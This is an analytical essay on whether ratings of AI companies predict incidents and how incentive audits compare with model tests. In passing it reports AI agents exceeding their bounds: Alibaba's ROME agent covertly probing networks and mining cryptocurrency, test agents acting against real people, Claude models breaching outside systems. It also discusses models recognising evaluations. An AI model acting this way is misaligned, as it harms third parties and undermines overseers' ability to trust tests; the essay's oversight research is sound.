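*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, is narrower but more detailed. Written mostly by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, it scores 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54%.

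Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. The scores measure written commitments, so a zero may mean only that the company left the subject out of its framework.

A high score can mislead too. xAI scored 50% on risk culture, partly because it said in its framework that it may survey employees about important future developments. Six months later, the AI Safety Index's experts gave xAI an F for governance, and the institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

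Five companies appear in both ratings, so it is possible to check how far the raters agree on governance.

| Company | Framework score for governance, December 2025 | Index grade for governance, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- |

The two lists have a rank correlation of 0.6, calculated from the companies' positions instead of their scores. Both raters put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but Google DeepMind is third in one list and last in the other. Some disagreement is natural, because one rater judged documents and the other judged legal structure and whistleblowing. But an insurer would have to choose which list to use.

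The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 framework scores, so others can check the scoring. They also fixed the scores before the incidents of 2026. Both choices make the scores easier to test later.

### Governance grades and harms grades

The Index grades current harms separately, which raises the question of whether companies with better governance do less harm. The table gives both grades, with each company's rank in brackets. Companies with the same grade share the average of the ranks they occupy.

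| Company | Governance | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (1) | B- (1) |
| OpenAI | C (2) | C (2.5) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (3) | C (2.5) |
| Meta | D+ (4) | D- (6.5) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (5) | C- (4.5) |
| Z.ai | F (7.5) | C- (4.5) |
| DeepSeek | F (7.5) | D- (6.5) |
| xAI | F (7.5) | F (8.5) |
| Mistral | F (7.5) | F (8.5) |

To find the rank correlation, subtract the average rank, 5, from every rank. Multiplying each company's two results together and adding up the products gives 47. Squaring the results and adding them up gives 55 for governance and 58 for harms. The correlation is then

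47/√(55 × 58) = 0.83

Chance would rarely produce a link this strong among nine companies. But the link doesn't show that one set of grades predicts the other, because the same panel gave both at the same time. Every expert received the evidence on all six subjects together, so an expert impressed by a company's whistleblowing policy may have graded its harms more leniently.

The harms grade also measures much more than incidents. Only one of its nine indicators covers the company's record of serious incidents and its response to them. Four are scores on standard safety tests of the company's models. Three cover watermarks, privacy and protection against tampering, and one covers military work.

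The grades are not a ranking of real harm. Mistral received an F, in large part because of poor results on the standard tests. The incident listed against it is a theft of its source code by hackers, which the company said did not affect its core systems or users' data. Anthropic received the best grade of the nine, although its entry includes press reports that its Claude model may have played a part in the targeting of a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the US military was still investigating.

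The correlation also depends heavily on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Among the other six companies, it falls to 0.35. The grades separate the three leading developers from the rest but hardly help to rank the others. The leaders may simply have enough money and staff both to write good policies and to do well on safety tests.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), an earlier edition, allows a slightly better check because its governance grades came before the harms grades they are compared with. It came out in December and covered eight of the nine companies. Its governance grades have a correlation of 0.91 with the harms grades from the next summer. However, six of the seven summer experts had also been on the December panel, and many of them may have kept their opinions. The December harms grades predict the summer ones almost as well, with a correlation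 of 0.86. With eight companies, the difference is too small to show that governance grades improve on past harms grades as a predictor.

xAI's record gives a rough idea of how the December grades worked as a warning. The company ranked fourth of eight overall, ahead of Meta and Alibaba. By early January, users of its chatbot Grok were producing sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. Researchers estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. Anyone relying on the overall rank would have been looking elsewhere. But xAI was also the only company with an F for current harms in December, so the narrower grade gave a better warning than the total, as it often did in other industries. This is a single case, and someone could have picked it because it fits.

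### Incidents and securities filings

Companies listed in the United States also rate themselves, in a sense, because they must tell investors about the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In November 2026 Allmendinger and colleagues reported how often these warnings had covered the AI incidents that followed. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found 1,901 in which a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident.

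The researchers sorted incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, such as false information and privacy. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk beforehand or in its next filing. This share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies warned of more types of risk.

Disclosure varied with who bore the harm. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of technical failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned investors about. That same month, changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings did not warn of this type of risk.

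Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose harms mainly when those harms might cost them money. They observed filings but not costs, so they could not confirm this. If they are right, an incentive auditor could read a company's filings as a rough list of the harms its managers expect to pay for. The company may have little financial reason to prevent a serious harm that is missing from the list.

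The study does not show that warnings predict incidents, because the researchers started with incidents and looked back for warnings. Suppose one company warns of 20 types of risk and another of two, and both then have incidents of the same two types. Both warned of every type of incident they had, but the first also warned of 18 types that did not occur. A company that warned of all 24 types would get a perfect result every year.

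The researchers partly tested for this by randomly shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents from the same year. After shuffling, 54% of technical failures still matched an earlier warning, compared with 62% in the real data. Most of the matches in the real data would therefore have occurred even if the particular warnings were unrelated to the particular failures.

The study also leaves out most of the companies that matter here, because private companies do not file these reports. It excluded OpenAI, which had more incidents in the databases than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic, which was still private.

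### Who notices an incident first

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents to investors. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined who discovers incidents. They initially screened the AI Incident Database down to 1,123 cases from 2020 to 2026, then removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480. Companies' own monitoring detected 24 of these, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

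The researchers searched the reports on each incident for signs that the company had monitored its system after release, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They found at least partial evidence of monitoring in 21 of the 24 cases detected internally (87.5%), but in only 5.3% of the other cases.

Much of this gap probably comes from the method. Mumtaz and colleagues counted how an incident came to light as part of the evidence of monitoring, so an incident caught by a company's own monitoring was very likely to pass. They also caution that companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and that incidents a company finds and fixes privately may never reach the database.

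All 480 cases are incidents, so the study cannot show whether companies that monitor their systems have fewer of them. An auditor with access to internal records could get closer to an answer by calculating the share of a company's known incidents that its own staff found first. If staff at one company found 30 of 40 and staff at another found 2 of 12, the first company has more incidents on record but probably knows far more about its own failures.

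### Why incident counts mislead

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, argue that raw counts cannot show whether such a rise means that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists paid more attention.

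*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents with an index of AI use and finds that use is rising substantially faster, which would mean fewer incidents per use. But its incident index combines real harms with lawsuits and with misuse that companies had blocked, so the comparison supports only a rough conclusion about whether incidents per use are rising or falling.

The same problems affect comparisons between companies. The table shows an invented example.

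| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 20 million |
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 40 |
| Share that the press reported | 50% | 10% |
| Incidents in the database | 50 | 4 |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Actual incidents per million users | 0.2 | 2 |

By raw count, the large company looks more than 12 times as bad as the small one. Dividing by users makes the small company look twice as bad as the large one, and also correcting for press attention makes it look ten times as bad. In practice, researchers know the number of incidents in the database and perhaps the number of users, but not the share of incidents that the press reported.

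Even the number of users is a crude measure of exposure. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a company that lets an AI agent run its payments all night each count as one user. The amount of text processed or the number of tasks completed would be a better measure, but companies publish such figures irregularly, if at all.

Incident counts are also biased against companies that detect and disclose misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. It published a report on the campaign, which now appears in its incident record. A company that had missed the attack, or kept quiet about it, would have fewer recorded incidents. The Index has a group of indicators for sharing information, so the same disclosure can raise both a company's grade and its incident count. A good rating could therefore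 go with more recorded incidents even if the rated practices reduced harm.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues count each continuing episode once. By that rule, the millions of images that Grok produced could count as a single incident, the same as one cruel message from Gemini. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that organisations define, classify and analyse AI incidents inconsistently, which makes cases hard to compare. Researchers would need to choose a definition and a severity scale before looking at any company's record.

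Incidents also take time to appear in databases. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving car incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. If other AI incidents take as long, anyone who checked a year's forecasts the following January would miss many incidents from the second half of the year.

### How long a test would take

Suppose researchers solve all these problems and divide the frontier companies into two equal groups, one with good scores and one with bad. Suppose also that companies with bad scores really do have twice as many serious incidents, 0.2 a year instead of 0.1. The number of company-years needed in each group is roughly

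(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 + 0.1)/(0.2 − 0.1)² = 235

A company-year is one company observed for one year. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together need about 470 company-years, so researchers would have to observe nine companies for about 52 years. By then they would expect about 47 incidents in the group with bad scores and 24 in the other.

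This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that no company's score changes in half a century and that companies with the same score have the same underlying risk. Companies also differ in size, customers and technology, which adds variation that could hide the effect of the score or create a false one.

If serious incidents were ten times as common, with companies in one group averaging two a year and those in the other averaging one, the same formula gives about 24 company-years per group. Nine companies would then provide enough data in a little over five years. Researchers can also get more data by counting smaller events that might have become disasters.

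### A better test

One such event occurred during a training run at Alibaba. An AI agent called ROME, without being told to, probed the company's internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency. A firewall flagged the activity. The damage seems to have been small, but a more capable agent behaving the same way might have done much more.

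Near misses have the same reporting problem as incidents, because companies with better monitoring find more of them. Researchers could correct for this by planting harmless test faults and checking how many the company's monitoring catches. Suppose one company catches eight of ten planted faults and records 40 near misses in a year, while another catches two of ten and records 20. The first probably had about 50 near misses and the second about 100, even though the second recorded fewer. The correction works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones.

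Researchers would also have to show that near misses come from the same weaknesses as serious harm. At BP's Texas City refinery, the number of minor injuries was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The number of rude chatbot answers could be as poor a guide to the risk of cyberattacks by AI agents. Attempts by agents to get around security controls look more relevant.

Even with more events, there would be only nine companies to compare. If four had good scores and five had bad ones, there would be 20 pairs of one good scorer and one bad scorer. In a simple rank-based test, the result would be statistically significant only if the company with the better score had the better record in at least 19 of those pairs, so a bad year at a single well-rated company could make the result non-significant.

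Scoring products instead of companies would help. If each of the nine companies had ten products, researchers would have 90 scores to compare. Products from one company share managers, and often the same underlying model, so they do not count as 90 independent cases. The usual adjustment is

effective number = number of products/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of products per company and ρ (rho) measures how alike products from the same company are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.2, the 90 products are worth about 32 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 16.

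Product scores also allow comparisons within a company, as in Cohn and Wardlaw's study of factories. Researchers could check whether products that a company rushed through testing had more near misses than those it took more time to test. The comparison could still mislead, because the riskiest products might have taken the longest to test.

Before any outcomes are known, researchers could publish the dated scores, the definition of an incident and the method of analysis. Other people who have not seen the scores should then decide which events count as incidents. The researchers should also make a simple forecast from each product's number of users and its near misses in the previous year, because an audit is worth its cost only if its scores predict incidents better than that forecast does.

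Self-driving cars would be a good first test of whether ratings track incidents. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has records of the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues used these records as a benchmark because the records avoid the worst problems of press coverage. Researchers could score the companies' pay plans, deadlines and decision rights, then compare the scores with later collisions per mile. A negative result would be a useful warning about the method, though a positive one would not prove that it works for chatbots.

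A larger group of companies would also help. Institutional Shareholder Services reviewed 3,048 US companies and found that 245 disclosed some board oversight of AI (cited in a 2026 article by the law firm Alston & Bird). If those companies averaged 0.1 incidents a year each and the others 0.2, one year of data would be ample to detect the difference. If the rates were a tenth as high, it would take about four years.

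Most of these companies use AI without developing frontier models, so the results might not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. The comparison could also make board attention to AI look harmful even if it helps, because boards probably focus most on AI at the companies that use it most, where more can go wrong. Researchers would have to compare companies that use similar amounts of AI, but few companies disclose how much they use.

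The six companies that promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 could make it possible to test whether ratings track incidents at frontier developers. If their auditors recorded dated scores for each product and counted near misses by a common definition, researchers could start comparing the two within a year or two. The September accord does not require auditors to do either.

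## What incentive audits and model tests each detect

Regulators and insurers must divide limited budgets between examining companies and testing models before researchers have enough incidents to test incentive audits against. The right division depends on which failures each method can detect and how much a warning from one adds to a warning from the other.

### The case for examining the company

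In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Brundage argues that outsiders should ask less often whether a particular AI system is safe and more often whether the company behind it is likely to cause a catastrophe. One practical reason is that companies change more slowly than their products. When Brundage wrote, Anthropic had publicly updated its safety policy at most four times, but in the same period it had launched more than four systems and changed many of them repeatedly. Assessors who test each system just before launch are always in a hurry, whereas a finding that a company follows its own policy applies to everything it makes.

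Incentives can outlast a model. A bonus plan that rewards launches affects every release while it is in force, including models nobody has designed yet. This is more true of governance than of financial pressure, which can change within a quarter. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-changing features such as governance in depth from time to time and monitoring fast-changing software automatically.

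An incentive audit also covers models the company never sells. A developer might keep its most capable model for its own researchers, who use it to design the next one. Outsiders who test only new products would miss it. The managers who gain from the faster research may also decide whether the model is safe to use, and the model has no customers who could complain about problems.

Some dangers do not come from a model's properties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives three examples: a foreign government stealing a poorly guarded algorithm, a badly vetted employee sabotaging safety systems, and a company quietly abolishing an internal check. It also describes a developer with two models, one highly capable but without knowledge of how to make biological weapons, the other weak but trained on dangerous biological data. Testing each model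 separately might miss what the two could do together.

Test results reduce risk only if the company acts on them. An auditor with access to internal information can trace what the company did with a bad result. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld one.

Brundage's hardest case is "the Volkswagen problem", his name for what happened when Volkswagen sold cars that detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. He argues that when a company has strong reasons to deceive, outsiders have to look beyond the product, for example by asking whether engineers were under pressure to cut costs or meet an unrealistic schedule, which is a question for an incentive auditor. But university researchers uncovered the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, so a better product test can also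 expose a deceptive company.

### The case for examining the model

Most of the harms that worry people would come from what a model does, and a company with good motives can misjudge how its model will behave. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with no AI products to sell. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. It then paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

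An auditor looking for launch bonuses or sales targets at AISI would presumably have found none. The institute tests models before their release, so it may still have had deadlines, and pressure may have played a part in the incident. But better pay plans would not have helped AISI predict what the agents would do.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, describes what outside testers can contribute. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), they can:

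- confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests, checking its methods or reviewing its reasoning
- apply their own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards
- supply expertise that the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons

Testers may discover that a biology test measures textbook knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, or that a model's score changes when they reword a question slightly. An incentive auditor is unlikely to notice either problem.

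The two methods are most alike when testers review how a company uses its test results to reach a decision. The testers may find that the company treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. An incentive auditor would also ask who gained from that mistake.

The Frontier Model Forum regards outside testing as a complement to corporate governance, not a replacement for it. It also describes developers choosing when and how deeply to involve testers. An incentive auditor could check whether developers involve testers early enough for a bad result to delay the launch.

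### Limits of model tests

Good testers are scarce, and even they can try only some of the ways people will use a model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

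A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic looked for changes in behaviour with tools that read some of a model's internal states. It linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outsiders therefore cannot correct the test results for this effect.

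Examining the company does not solve this problem. Volkswagen's engineers built the deception into their cars, but a model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so an auditor could interview every employee and find nobody with anything to hide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

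### Four kinds of failure

The table sorts failures by what people at the company knew beforehand and by who caused them.

| Failure | What model testers could find | What an incentive auditor could find |
|---|---|---|
| Known and ignored | a fault that staff already know about | who knew, who went ahead, and what they gained |
| Untested for lack of time | the fault, if they run the missing test | which tests the company dropped, and why |
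| Unknown to anyone | the fault, if they try the right thing | perhaps a reason why nobody looked |
| Caused by users | safeguards that a determined user can get around | revenue from misuse, or too few staff to investigate it |

Incentive auditors have the clearest advantage over model testers when a company knows about a problem and ignores it, because another test would mostly confirm what staff had already reported. An outside test result can still help if it reaches a regulator or customer whom the company cannot ignore.

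Incentive audits and model tests work best together on failures that a company didn't test for because it ran out of time. Suppose a company planned 40 tests and finished 30 before its launch. An outside tester with time for ten tests could easily repeat ones the company had already run. An auditor who has seen the original plan can tell the tester which ten were skipped.

A model can misbehave without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which came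 to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

An auditor who examined pay and deadlines that spring would not have found the configuration error. But the evidence of the January incident had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months, so the auditor could have asked whether anyone had the time or a reason to read them. A failure can remain unknown because it is hard to find or because nobody is looking. The tests also led to the incidents in the AISI and Anthropic cases, so more testing isn't automatically safer.

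A company may even prefer not to look for dangers in its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers would have a reason to avoid investigating those properties. An auditor should therefore ask what a company would lose by discovering a danger, as well as by acting on one.

Testers can check whether a model refuses a user's harmful request, but some requests are harmful only in context. Brundage gives the example of heavy traffic from people looking for flaws in an open-source program. They could be its maintainers, who want to repair it, or government hackers, who want to exploit it. The model might receive the same questions from both, so the company needs staff who investigate accounts. An auditor can check how many investigators the company employs, and whether anyone would lose a bonus for closing a large customer's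 account.

An audit can replace some model tests. If auditors establish that a company reruns its safety tests after every change to a model and acts on the results, outsiders need to repeat fewer of them. A customer who only wants to know whether today's version leaks data can rely on a test without an incentive audit. But neither method can replace the other for all four kinds of failure, which is one reason the higher assurance levels described earlier require access to both models and company records.

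### Combining two warnings

An invented example shows how much evidence two warnings can provide together. Suppose 100 of 2,000 companies (5%) will have a serious incident next year. Incentive auditors warn about 60 of these 100 and 570 of the other 1,900. Their warnings are therefore twice as common among companies that will have an incident (60% compared with 30%), a likelihood ratio of 2. Model testers warn about 50% of the companies that will have an incident and 10% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 5.

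To combine the warnings, start with the odds of an incident, which are 100 to 1,900, or 1 to 19. If the warnings are independent, multiply the odds by each ratio:

after the audit warning: (1/19) × 2 = 2/19, a chance of 2/21, or 9.5%

after both warnings: (2/19) × 5 = 10/19, a chance of 10/29, or 34%

Independence here means that, among companies with the same outcome, a test warning is no more likely when the audit has also given one. This may not hold in practice, because the auditor and the tester might rely on the same worried engineer, or the tester might read the audit first and search harder for faults. The last row of the table assumes that the test is as accurate overall as before but its warnings overlap more with the auditors'.

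| Companies | Later have an incident | Do not | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| With an audit warning | 60 | 570 | 9.5% |
| With both warnings, independent | 30 | 57 | 34% |
| With both warnings, dependent | 36 | 114 | 24% |

Among companies with an audit warning, testers now warn about 60% of those that will have an incident and 20% of those that won't, so the test's likelihood ratio has fallen from 5 to 3. If testers warned only about companies the auditors had already flagged, the chance of an incident after both warnings would be 21%, the same as after a test warning alone, and the audit would add no information. Auditors and testers should therefore record their conclusions before they see each other's.

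An audit can also change how much a clean test result is worth. After an audit warning, a clean result from an independent test lowers the chance of an incident from 9.5% to 5.5%. But suppose the auditor also learns that the company cut the test short to meet a deadline, and that the shorter test catches only 20% of the companies heading for an incident instead of 50%. If the shorter test raises false alarms as often as the full one, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.6%. The company could truthfully report that its model had passed, even though the result would be weak evidence of safety.

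### Using audits to decide what to test

Even a weak warning can help testers decide where to look. Suppose outside testers have time for only 630 of the 2,000 companies. If they choose at random, they will reach about 32 of the 100 that are heading for an incident. If they choose the 630 that auditors warned about, they will reach 60, even though nine out of ten of those warnings are false alarms.

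The best real-world evidence on targeting comes from US workplace inspections. Each year, OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that listed workplaces for inspection if their injury rates two years earlier had been among the highest. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect.

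Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to measure what inspections achieved. They estimated that each one led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They then calculated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by making the same number of inspections elsewhere. Conversable Economist (2024) quotes the results:

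| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injury rates two years earlier (actual programme) | 1.0 times |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times |

Most of the gain came from looking at four years of injury rates instead of one. As Conversable Economist explains, injury rates vary a lot from year to year, so a workplace could get onto OSHA's list after a single bad year and fix the problem before an inspector arrived. An incentive auditor should similarly give more weight to pressure that lasts through several releases than to one rushed launch.

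The effect of the inspections themselves is less certain than the 9% suggests. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, relies on the analysis the researchers specified in advance. That analysis found 4% fewer serious injuries at inspected workplaces, just short of statistical significance. The 4% figure is cautious because it does not adjust for the roughly 24% of lottery losers that were inspected within the next three years.

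The study supports targeted testing, but it doesn't show that a weak predictor is good enough to direct the tests. Its model explained 68% of the variation in later injuries at workplaces that the researchers had not used to build it. That is far better than any known indicator for AI companies, although some of the accuracy probably came from larger workplaces having more injuries. The model relied largely on past injuries, industry and size, and its closest measure of financial pressure was a credit score based on how promptly a business paid its bills. The case for using a weak incentive audit to direct tests therefore rests mainly on arithmetic like that in the example.

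Other kinds of misconduct might also help testers choose what to test. Finkel (2013), in *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, reported early results from a project that combined OSHA's records with those of the environmental regulator. Judging by the penalties, OSHA found conditions more than five times as severe at sites that persistently broke environmental rules as at sites the environmental regulator had not inspected. Some of this gap may reflect differences between industries. Finkel also expected financial turmoil to be a warning sign but had not yet tested this.

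Targeting could encourage companies to hide problems, but Johnson and colleagues found no sign that workplaces had under-reported injuries to stay just below OSHA's cutoff. The cutoff usually changed from year to year and applied to figures from two years before, so managers would have struggled to aim for it. Workplaces just above the cutoff were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below, but the ones above it that OSHA did not visit had no fewer injuries afterwards. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list, so an announced threat might work better, but the study gives regulators little reason to rely on threatening tests without carrying them out.

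A regulator of AI companies could choose most of the products it tests by their audit scores and the rest by lottery, without telling testers which were which. The lottery would give every company some chance of being tested. Comparing the two groups would also show whether the scores help to find faults, without the regulator having to wait decades for enough incidents. If testers found serious faults in 30% of the products chosen by score and 15% of those chosen at random, about 120 products in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
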